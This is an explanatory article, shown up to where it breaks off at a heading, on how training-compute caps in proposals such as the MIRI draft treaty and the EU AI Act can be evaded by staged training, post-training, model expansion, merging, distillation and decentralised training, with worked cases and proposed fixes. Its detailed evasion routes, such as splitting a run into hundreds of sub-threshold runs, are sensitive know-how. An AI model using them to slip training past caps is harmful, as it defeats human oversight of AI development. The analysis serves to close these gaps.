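# Rules against splitting, combining or distilling AI training runs to stay under compute caps

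## Training-compute caps and the ways around them

A training-compute cap prohibits anyone from training an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Several proposals for slowing or halting the development of advanced AI rely on such a cap, because the most capable models take enormous amounts of computation and the specialised chips that supply it are expensive enough for governments to track. The European Union's AI Act has a milder rule, which uses training computation to identify models whose developers must test and report. Both kinds of rule depend on how the computation is counted, and some ways of training make it hard to count. Developers can train a model in stages, combine several separately trained models into one, or teach a small model with the outputs of a large one. The resulting model can take far more computation to produce than any single training run used.

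### What the rules measure

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. Chip makers state a chip's speed in FLOP per second, while a cap limits the total number of FLOP used in training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares that total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that executes 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9×10^20 in a week. At that speed, 10^24 FLOP would take roughly 5,300 of these chips for a week, or a hundred of them for a year.

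Even counting operations requires conventions, because chips can calculate with numbers stored in 16 bits or, faster and less exactly, in 8. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the raw number of operations or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot halve the count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. The paper is a draft treaty, published that November by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI expects that a superintelligence, meaning an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would most likely cause a catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods.

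An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, and a training run is one continuous computation that adjusts them. Pre-training is the first large run, which uses a broad mass of data and gives the model its general abilities. Post-training is all later training, including fine-tuning on smaller, specially chosen data and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Scher and colleagues' agreement also treats any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect as post-training.

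During training, developers save checkpoints, copies of the model's parameters from which training can continue. Checkpoints protect weeks of work against a hardware failure. They also make a run's boundaries hard to define, since a developer can stop at a checkpoint, wait a month, copy the file to another building or company, and resume training there.

There is no agreed standard for which of this computation to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, even though they estimated that post-training and similar enhancements could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. Fine-tuning usually took only about 1 percent as much computation as pre-training, and measuring every version would be a heavy burden because downstream developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. That burden remains, but the share is no longer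 so small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has grown in importance relative to pre-training, as has the computation spent on running a finished model. A rule that counts only pre-training therefore leaves out a growing share of the computation.

### Why computation stands in for capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do. Nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, but a developer can calculate the compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data.

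The inference from computation to danger has several steps. As developers increase computation, parameters and data, a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) falls fairly smoothly, following regularities known as scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability at practical tasks, which tends to go with greater potential for harm. Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of training compute, still call it a very crude proxy for risk, because none of these correlations is perfect. The relationship between loss and ability is particularly uneven. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2×10^22 FLOP.

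The relationship between compute and ability also changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for two years, 10^24 FLOP would be enough to reach the ability that takes 9×10^24 today. This is one reason their draft also restricts research into better training methods.

Heim and Koessler list as one advantage of training compute that it is hard to game, because with a given method, a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model. This holds for a developer who starts from scratch, but one who starts from an existing checkpoint or the outputs of a stronger model needs much less compute, because an earlier run has already done the computation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) discusses several techniques that exploit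 this, including fine-tuning, distillation (training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model) and model expansion (adding new parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it).

They also discuss inference, the running of a finished model, which a count of training compute would miss unless the rule listed it separately. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the optimal amount of inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing training-compute regimes and found that none attaches an obligation to inference.

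How much this matters depends on what people can build under the limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for training limits to be effective: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and models trainable below the limit must not be dangerous. Staged training, merging and distillation mainly affect the second condition, because they let a developer make a more capable model without any single run exceeding the limit.

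### Caps and thresholds

A cap makes it unlawful to train a model with more than a set number of FLOP, while a threshold allows it but adds duties for the developer, such as reporting or testing. The MIRI draft uses "threshold" for both, so its "Strict Threshold" is a cap.

| FLOP | Source | What follows above that amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Duties: the developer submits code, data and an estimate of the FLOP, and needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
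| 10^23 | Same draft | Prohibition on post-training runs |
| 10^24 | Same draft | Prohibition on all training runs |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Duties: notifying the European Commission, evaluating the model, mitigating risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity |

Scher and colleagues chose the lowest figure so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. The largest cluster their draft leaves unmonitored is 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic, these chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

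The cap is low by present standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took 3×10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 as of mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* puts the number above 10^25 at about 30 in the same year. A ban on new training would leave these models in existence, many with openly released parameters, and several of the ways around a cap start from them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists published proposals that would ban training at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP.

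Heim and Koessler think that a measure as crude as training compute should trigger only light, reversible requirements, with closer evaluation deciding the rest. On that view, a threshold is a sensible first filter, but a permanent cap is hard to justify. Scher and colleagues agree that the measure is imperfect but argue that the limit should err low, because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and the harm from setting it too high would be so large. Under their proposal, an international technical body could grant exemptions for things like medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. Their argument is reasonable if one shares their estimate of the danger, but it makes the method of counting compute matter more, because a developer who slips under a cap may have built exactly the model it was meant to prevent, while one who slips under a threshold has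 avoided some duties that a regulator with other powers may still impose.

Caps on training compute appear to exist only as proposals. Every regime in the *Beyond Training* review imposes obligations above a compute threshold, and none prohibits training beyond it. In the United States, President Trump revoked the executive order that had required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have regulated models above the same amount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

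The nearest thing to a statutory cap is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would stop anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning systems at 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department was staffed and had safety rules in place. The bill was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. At the end of that month, Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for legislation with independent safety testing and a possible waiting period before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. He did not call for a pause or a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for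 AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### Four ways of counting

A per-run count compares each training run with the cap separately. A per-model count adds up all the training of one model, plus listed extras such as generating its training data. A per-lineage count adds up the computation of a model and of every earlier model whose parameters or outputs went into it. A per-developer count adds up all the relevant computation by one organisation in a set period. The MIRI draft uses a per-run count, supplemented by a lower cap on post-training, while the EU's threshold is closest to a per-model count.

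These counts give the same answer for a company that trains one model from scratch in a single run. They give different answers in the seven hypothetical cases below, which all assume a cap of 10^24 FLOP. No new training run in these cases exceeds the cap, so a per-run count without a supplement like MIRI's would allow all seven, which is the problem in the first five.

- Case A: A developer trains one model in four stages of 9×10^23 FLOP, each continuing from the checkpoint that the previous stage left. The finished model has had 3.6×10^24.
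- Case B: A developer trains a shared base model with 5×10^23 FLOP and makes four copies. It trains each copy separately with another 4×10^23, then merges the four by combining their parameters into a single model. Any one branch, counted together with the base, comes to 9×10^23 and stays under the cap. The merged model draws on 2.1×10^24.
- Case C: A developer trains a student with 5×10^23 FLOP on the outputs of a teacher that predates the cap and took 4×10^25 to train. Generating the outputs costs 10^22. All the new computation together is about half the cap, and the teacher's training was forty times the cap.
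- Case D: A developer trains ten successive models with 3×10^23 FLOP each. Every model starts from scratch, and after the first, each learns from data that the one before it wrote. No parameters pass down the chain. The ten runs add up to 3×10^24, apart from whatever it costs to write the data.
- Case E: Two affiliated firms train one model in turn. The first spends 6×10^23 FLOP and hands over a checkpoint, and the second spends another 6×10^23. Each firm has used well under the cap and the model has had 1.2×10^24.

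The other two cases are harmless, and a rule that forbids them has a cost to set against whatever it prevents.

- Case F: One laboratory trains five unrelated models with 3×10^23 FLOP each, and neither parameters nor outputs pass between them. The laboratory's total is 1.5×10^24, though no model has had even a third of the cap.
- Case G: A hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, for its own use. The model took 4×10^24 FLOP to train, four times the cap. The hospital adds 10^20, which is one forty-thousandth of that and less than four days' work for a single A100.

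## Training one model in stages

Case A, in which a developer trains one model in four stages, works because a training run has no natural end. At each step, the chips run the model on a batch of data, measure its errors and shift the parameters slightly to reduce them. The next step depends on the current parameters, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps of recent shifts, the step size and the remaining data. A developer who saves all of this with the checkpoint can later resume with exactly the same next step. Apart from small rounding differences, four stages of 9×10^23 FLOP produce the same model as one run of 3.6×10^24 FLOP, but a rule that counts compute per run would prohibit only the single run.

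Pistillo and Villalobos point out that pre-training and fine-tuning rely on the same basic operations, so new data or a new purpose does not change the kind of computation involved.

The developer does have to plan ahead. Developers commonly increase a model's parameters and its training data in equal proportion. Computation is roughly the product of the two, so each grows with the square root of the computation, and a model meant for 3.6×10^24 FLOP should have about twice as many parameters as one meant for 9×10^23. After one stage, the larger model has had too little data for its size and is probably worse than a smaller model that received the same computation. The developer in Case A can accept this because three more stages will follow. An inspector who finds a model twice the usual size for its declared budget therefore has a reason to ask what the developer plans next.

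### Post-training as a further stage

Most developers who train in stages have no cap to evade. They pre-train one base model and build several releases on it. The later stages used to add little computation. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of the total, according to a 2025 article by Google DeepMind staff and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

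Reasoning training has since changed the proportions. It is a kind of post-training, usually with reinforcement learning, that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 took less than 10 percent as much computation as pre-training GPT-4o, the model from which o1 probably started. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took roughly 6×10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the 3×10^24 or so used to pre-train its base model, DeepSeek-V3. If a cap of 10^24 FLOP applied to each run separately, anyone could lawfully repeat that reinforcement learning on the same base, even though pre-training the base took about three times the cap.

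Epoch AI also found that the computation used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training computation grew four- to fivefold a year. Another tenfold increase from o1's share would have made reasoning training about equal to pre-training. Growth that fast cannot last long once reasoning training dominates the budget. But in 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* described a shift towards reinforcement learning, so the 2025 shares are probably too low for today's models.

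The gains were large for the computation used. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o scored 50 percent and o1 scored 95. R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Part of o1's lead comes from the extra computation it uses while answering, and the method needs a strong base model. Even so, Epoch AI judges that using the same computation for more pre-training would hardly have raised GPT-4o's scores.

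This makes successive releases harder to regulate than Case A. Suppose a company makes four releases from one base model, each adding 6×10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning to the one before. The additions total 2.4×10^24 FLOP, but no single run exceeds 10^24. A rule that totals the stages would catch the company, but it would still count a FLOP of reasoning training the same as a FLOP of pre-training, and on Epoch AI's evidence the reasoning training can add much more ability.

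### Growing the model between stages

A developer can train a small model and later enlarge it through model expansion, either by deriving new neurons from the existing ones or by initialising the new parameters separately. The enlarged model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch, because part of it is already trained.

Expansion, like other staged training, lets a developer keep two runs under the cap even when their sum exceeds it. It can also reduce the sum. Pistillo and Villalobos report that it saves 20 to 76 percent of the computation needed to train from scratch. In one comparison they reproduce, enlarged models matched ordinary ones with about half the computation. Training the small starting model took only 1 percent of the total, so leaving that run out of the count would not explain the saving.

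The range comes from papers published between 2022 and 2024, and the models named in them are small by present standards, with at most a few hundred million parameters. One method saved 44.7 percent on BERT-Base, an early language model from Google, but only 22.5 percent on GPT2-Medium. Another saved 76.4 percent, the top of the range, on DeiT-B, which classifies images, but 59.9 percent on a small GPT model and 39.2 percent on BERT-Base. For language models, the highest saving in FLOP is about 60 percent. None of these experiments shows what expansion would save on a model trained with about 10^24 FLOP.

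Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering the threshold for any model whose developer used expansion, to half its normal value or, more cautiously, to about a fifth. A cap of 10^24 would then become 5×10^23 or 2×10^23. If expansion saves only 20 percent at this scale, an expanded model that stops at 5×10^23 is equivalent to one trained from scratch with 6.25×10^23, so the rule forbids a good deal of training that the cap would otherwise allow. Adding up the compute used in every stage is a sounder first rule because it does not depend on the size of the saving. A lower threshold for expanded models could follow if someone measured the saving on large models. Under either rule, someone must read the training code to see whether a run begins from random parameters or from those of an earlier model.

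### The 15 percent rule

Pistillo and Villalobos considered counting all fine-tuning but rejected the idea for much the same reasons as Heim and Koessler. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than a million at the end of 2024, and over 80,000 of those were modified versions of Meta's Llama. To separate this ordinary work from "disguised model retraining", Pistillo and Villalobos count fine-tuning towards the threshold only once it exceeds 15 percent of the computation originally used to train the model. The European Commission uses a cutoff of one-third for a related purpose.

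They wrote the rule for the revoked American executive order, but it fits a cap equally well. The 15 percent comes from a scaling law in the 2022 *Chinchilla* paper, in which DeepMind researchers measured how a language model's loss depends on its size and its data. In the form that Pistillo and Villalobos use, loss L falls with computation C as follows:

L is proportional to C^(−0.15)

From the paper's data they estimate that measured loss varies by about 1 percent (one standard deviation) through chance alone. To be 95 percent confident that a model has improved, one needs a drop of about two standard deviations, or 2 percent. The new loss must then be 0.98 times the old:

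(C_new / C_old)^(−0.15) = 0.98

C_new / C_old = 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

The developer needs 14.4 percent more computation, which Pistillo and Villalobos round up to 15 to avoid false positives.

The derivation gives the smallest improvement distinguishable from noise, which need not be the smallest improvement that matters. The result also depends on how precisely the loss is measured. If the loss varied by only half a percent, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 7 percent.

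Whether test loss is the right measure depends on the kind of training. Test loss is the model's loss on text it has not seen in training, and the scaling law describes how it changes when a developer continues pre-training with more data of the same sort, as in Case A. The fourfold increase in computation in that case should cut the loss by about 19 percent. The second stage alone adds 100 percent of the original computation, so the rule counts it immediately, and the total of 1.8×10^24 exceeds the cap.

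The measure fails for reasoning training. By the same law, 10 percent more pre-training would lower the loss by 1.4 percent, too little to detect. Yet o1 gained 29 points on GPQA Diamond from reasoning training that probably took less than that 10 percent, with some help from longer answers. The rule would count R1-Zero's reasoning training, at 20 percent, but not o1's. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says more generally that cross-entropy loss, the technical name for this measure, is "itself meaningless" until someone ties it to what a model can do in the world.

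Pistillo and Villalobos support a generous threshold with studies from 2023 and 2024 which found that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. But those studies came before reasoning training was common, and Pistillo and Villalobos note an exception, a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the pre-training computation. Their 15 percent threshold is reasonable for detecting disguised retraining. Reinforcement learning seems to need a lower one, but Epoch AI's examples are too few to determine where to set it.

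The rule does not affect most harmless work. The hospital's fine-tuning in Case G is far below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos also argue that only large organisations would cross it, since 15 percent of a 10^26 run would cost over $15 million. That argument is weaker when the cap is low. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 run at around a million dollars, so 15 percent would cost about $150,000, which many universities and mid-sized firms could afford. A firm that adds 1.5×10^23 FLOP to an open-weight model of 9×10^23, perhaps to improve its legal translation, would bring the total to 1.05×10^24 and exceed a 10^24 cap.

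To find a breach, a regulator must know how much computation was used in the original training and how much was added later. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that developers report when the added computation passes 15 percent of the original, adapting the EU's requirement to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing its threshold. They acknowledge that many models have no public estimate of their training computation. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model may therefore have no way of knowing what 15 percent of the original computation is.

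### Why the additions must be totalled

The rule as Pistillo and Villalobos wrote it applies to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate". Without the last few words it would fail. Suppose a regulator compares each addition with the latest version of the model, and a developer always adds 14 percent. No addition reaches the line, so none counts. After two additions the model has had 1.30 times its original computation, after five 1.93 times, and after ten:

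1.14^10 = 3.7

A model that began at 9×10^23 FLOP ends at 3.3×10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as in Case A. Each of the ten additions lowers the loss by slightly less than the 2 percent that Pistillo and Villalobos regard as detectable, and together they lower it by about 18 percent.

If a rule totals the additions, a developer can't keep extending a model by just under 15 percent at a time. Two such additions come to about 30 percent of the original computation, which exceeds the 15 percent threshold, so all of it counts toward the cap. The developer can still add up to 15 percent without it counting, so a model that began exactly at the cap could end at 1.15 times the cap.

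The starting point also has to stay fixed. If each release counted as a new model with its own original computation, the developer could reset the running total by publishing a new version, and the compounding would begin again. The regulator therefore needs a record that follows the model from one release to the next. When the model changes hands or is used to build other models, that record starts to become a full count of the computation used across a model's ancestry.

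### The MIRI draft and Case A

Scher and colleagues cap post-training at a fixed 10^23 FLOP instead of a percentage. Article II of their draft defines pre-training as the run that first optimises a model's parameters, before any adaptation to particular tasks, and post-training as a run after that.

In Case A, the first stage is pre-training and uses 9×10^23 FLOP, which is lawful if the inspectors approve it. The draft bars the three later stages because each follows pre-training and uses nine times the post-training cap. Article II treats pre-training as a single run, so the developer could not make these stages lawful by arguing that they are still pre-training because the model has not yet specialised in anything. If the second stage belongs to the pre-training run, that run totals 1.8×10^24 FLOP and exceeds the general cap, and if it is a separate run, it exceeds the post-training cap.

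A better reply relies on Scher and colleagues' commentary on Article IV, where they explain that they mean the 10^23 cap for models that predate the agreement. Governments cannot stop people from using the openly released ones, but they can try to prevent large modifications. If the cap covered only those older models, the later stages in Case A would face just the general cap of 10^24, and the draft would allow all four stages. However, the wording of Article II suggests that the cap covers newer models too, because it defines post-training for all models and then adds training on older models as a further category. MIRI's May 2026 summary also states the cap without restricting it to older models. The wider reading is more natural, but negotiators would have to settle the point because the answer to Case A depends on it.

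Enlarging a model raises a similar question, which is whether the result counts as a new model. Its developer could claim that it does, because it contains parameters that no run has optimised, and that pre-training it may therefore use 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^23. Article II does not settle the question.

The fixed cap of 10^23 FLOP is stricter than the 15 percent rule for models above about 6.7×10^23 FLOP and looser for smaller ones. It equals about 3 percent of the compute originally used to train DeepSeek-V3. The draft would bar reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero's, which used about six times the cap. It would also bar harmless fine-tuning above the cap unless the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement, granted an exemption. Case G stays well below 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts.

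Articles II and IV do not expressly add up repeated runs. After the first stage of Case A, a developer could try to reach 3.6×10^24 with 28 post-training runs, each slightly under 10^23. Each run would exceed 10^22 and so need approval from the inspectors, who may refuse it. The agency can also demand checkpoints and pause a whole class of runs. The inspectors would very likely notice the total before approving all 28 runs, but the text does not require them to refuse.

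The gap is wider below 10^22 FLOP, because Article IV allows those runs without oversight or approval. Splitting all of Case A into runs of slightly under 10^22 FLOP produces a little over 360 runs. The series would take about seven years on 16 H100 chips, the largest unmonitored cluster, though the developer could shorten this by spreading the work over many small clusters with low-communication training. In a monitored data centre, 10,000 H100 chips could finish the series in about 100 hours, since they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 1,000 seconds by Scher and colleagues' figures.

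The other articles contain no rule that adds runs together, though several would get in the way:

- Article V forbids owners of small, unmonitored sets of chips from moving them between sites to defeat monitoring. It has no equivalent for dividing up training.
- Article VII puts inspectors, cameras or power and network sensors in the data centre, and lets the agency restrict the connections between chips so that they can run models but not train them. Inspectors would probably notice 100 hours of nearly continuous training. They would still have to decide whether 360 permitted runs amount to a prohibited one.
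- Article VIII comes nearest to an anti-evasion rule. It restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds in Article IV". Resuming from a checkpoint needs no research, since every large developer already does it.
- Article XI lets one country question another about an ambiguous situation. The other country has five days to explain itself, which is longer than the 100 hours the training would take.

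Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this gap. Elsewhere in the commentary they describe the limits as applying to the total operations used to train an AI, but Article IV regulates runs. A sentence added to Article II could fix this by counting all earlier training of the same model since the agreement took effect as part of any run. Training before that date has to be excluded, because otherwise the many existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would break the cap with their first fine-tuning. The agency could add the sentence without amending the treaty, because Article XIV already lets it change definitions, subject to a veto by either the United States or China.

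## Merging models that were trained separately

Training in stages puts all the computation into one line of checkpoints. In Case B, the developer divides it among four copies of a base model, trains the copies at the same time and combines their parameters at the end. Averaging four models of 70 billion parameters needs no training data and takes about 3×10^11 operations, which an A100 running at its theoretical speed would finish in roughly a millisecond. Merging therefore uses almost no compute that could count toward a limit on each training run.

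### Averages and task vectors

The simplest way to merge models is to average their parameters. The models need the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of parameters, so that each parameter in one model has a counterpart in the others.

Task arithmetic works with the changes that training made. A task vector is the list of differences between a fine-tuned model's parameters (W_i) and those of its base (W_0). The developer adds up the task vectors, scales the sum by a chosen number λ and adds the result to the base:

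task vector i = W_i − W_0

W_merged = W_0 + λ × (sum of the task vectors)

If λ is 1 divided by the number of models, the result is the plain average. In a toy example, a developer makes two copies of a base model with three parameters, then fine-tunes one on code and the other on law.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Code model | 2.4 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
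| Law model | 2.0 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Code task vector | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Law task vector | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Merged by averaging | 2.2 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| Merged by task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 0.5 |

For the first two parameters, averaging keeps half of each change and task arithmetic keeps all of it. Training moved the third parameter in opposite directions in the two models, so the changes cancel. Researchers call this interference, and many merging methods exist to reduce it. TIES, for example, discards the smallest changes and, where the rest disagree in direction, keeps only those on the majority side.

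### Why the models need a common base

Two networks can do the same job with their internal units, called neurons, in a different order. Suppose one network's first neuron responds to dates and its second to place names, while a network that started from different random values has the two reversed. Averaging the networks gives two neurons that each respond weakly to both dates and place names. Copies of one base model mostly avoid this problem because their neurons start in the same order.

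Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) write in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* that the loss usually stays low along a straight line between the parameters of two fine-tuned copies of a model, so a model with parameters in between, such as their average, also works. They attribute this to the training that the copies shared.

Developers can still merge models that had different starting values if they first match up the models' neurons. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis, presents a method that aligns several networks at once and tests it on image classifiers such as ResNet50, which are far smaller than a language model trained with 10^24 FLOP. For now, merging normally requires a common base model, which helps a regulator because a record of that base would connect the branches.

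### What merging gains and loses

Merging whatever models are available improves performance only slightly. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each. They merged the versions in groups of two to twelve, using six methods, and scored the results on 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic, the oldest method, gave reliable gains. With two versions, the merged model beat its base about half the time, and there was no gain on average. The gain was about 0.5 percent with four versions, the number of branches in Case B, and about 1 percent with all twelve.

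Some merges performed worse than the base model. With all twelve versions merged, the TSV-Merge method scored 2.4 percent below the base and Iso-C 5.4 percent below. For one of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B, no merge of four or more versions matched the best single version. Different people had made these versions for unrelated purposes, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a developer who trains the branches in order to merge them.

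Horoi and colleagues found that improving separately trained models often fails to improve the model made by merging them. They fine-tuned copies of T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, on seven tasks for up to 2,048 steps. Between step 256 and step 2,048, the copies' average accuracy on their own tasks rose from 78.2 to 81.9 percent, but the merged model's accuracy fell by at least 2.4 points with every method except plain averaging, which was worse overall. They attribute the decline to the late steps, when the copies mostly memorise a few hard examples and the changes that store them interfere with one another. Merging by task arithmetic showed the same pattern on a T5 model with 3 billion parameters.

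This is probably a serious obstacle to Case B, where each branch receives 80 percent as much computation as the base did, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. The branches merged in these experiments had all trained for much less time than that.

### Branching on purpose

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) write in *Branch and Consolidate* that leading developers increasingly train specialist models from a shared checkpoint and then combine them into one model. They studied six specialists at Kuaishou, a Chinese technology company, all trained from one checkpoint of a 35-billion-parameter model. The specialists averaged 73.7 points in their own fields, compared with 70.1 for the checkpoint. Merging them by plain weight averaging recovered 24 percent of that gain, task arithmetic 37 percent and TIES 42 percent. All three merged models were slightly worse than the checkpoint at general reasoning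 and at using tools over several turns.

Liang and colleagues did much better by training the averaged model further. In 164 updates they used a form of distillation, teaching it to imitate each specialist on that specialist's kind of question. They then merged in the specialists for the skills that still lagged and ran ten more updates. The final model recovered 97 percent of the gain and beat the specialist in perception. On this evidence, a developer can train skills in parallel and get nearly all of the gain into one model, but doing so takes a further training run, which would be counted even under a rule that measures compute per run.

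A developer can also keep the branches' parameters side by side in a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has several alternative blocks of parameters in a layer, called experts, and a small router that chooses which experts process each piece of input. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) includes this architecture in its survey of merging methods. To build such a model from the four branches in Case B, the developer would install each branch's blocks as separate experts, average the parameters outside the blocks, and train the router. The blocks don't interfere with one another because they aren't averaged. Storing them takes up to four times as much memory, but each piece of input uses only the experts that the router picks.

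Training the router may be the only run that involves the whole assembled model, and that run can be small. A regulator who looked only at that run would see a large model with very little training. As with the oversized model in Case A, this mismatch is a reason to ask where the parameters came from.

### Merging throughout a training run

The methods so far merge once or twice. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, merges over and over during a single run. Normally the chips in a run share their corrections after every step, which requires very fast links between them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size this way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years. DiLoCo reduces the traffic as follows:

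1. Every site receives the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy for a set number of steps on its own share of the data.
3. Each site sends out the difference between its new parameters and the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences and apply the average to the shared copy, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds, and the next round begins.

Apart from its sign, the difference each site sends is the task vector of one short round of training, up to 500 steps in the original experiments. Because the rounds are short and every site draws on the same mix of data, the copies stay close together. This is probably why DiLoCo avoids the losses that Horoi and colleagues measured after long separate training.

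Some computation is still wasted. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as many FLOP as one site for the same result. The 2026 figures are better, at least for small models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a version of DiLoCo in which no site has to wait for the others. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained this way by eight groups of chips on a trillion tokens (words and word fragments), averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for a model trained the ordinary way. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that run took about 3×10^22 FLOP.

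The Google researchers found comparable performance up to 9 billion parameters, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports the same for a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four regions of the United States. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) noted that researchers mostly compared loss and seldom checked how such models performed after fine-tuning. The Google team checked this and found that its method did not hinder post-training.

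*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact merge of earlier methods with an approximate one that leaves small differences between the copies, and the model still learns about as well. The sites never need to hold exactly the same model during training, so an inspector could not rely on finding identical files at two sites.

### The largest run so far

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest model pre-trained over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could take part, though each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The participants merged their copies of the model every 30 steps and compressed what they sent more than 146-fold. An estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives 4.8×10^23 FLOP, just under half of a 10^24 cap.

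On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1 percent, against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained centrally on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6 against LLaMA's 84.3. Because the data and training recipes differed, the scores can't show how much spreading out the run affected performance. Communication added little time, about 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computing, according to the podcast Own Your Mind.

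Lidin and colleagues call the run the largest of its kind in both compute and model size. The size record still stood in July 2026, according to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). The compute claim is less certain, because in December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest earlier runs used between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP.

Companies can also spread a run over their own data centres, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats separately from training by volunteers. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model in several data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, although the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. Companies can have reasons for doing this that are unrelated to evading caps, such as power supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve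 AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres.

How much this matters to a regulator depends on where the cap is. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models. Although these runs were growing about twentyfold a year, it did not expect them to catch up this decade. Transformer's reassurance was that only around a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a leading model, even across several sites. Neither point is very reassuring if the cap is 10^24 FLOP, because Covenant-72B came within a factor of about two of that figure.

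Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across separate machines than pre-training, because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which the machines can do with little communication. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines helped generate attempts for post-training a 32-billion-parameter model.

### One merge or thousands

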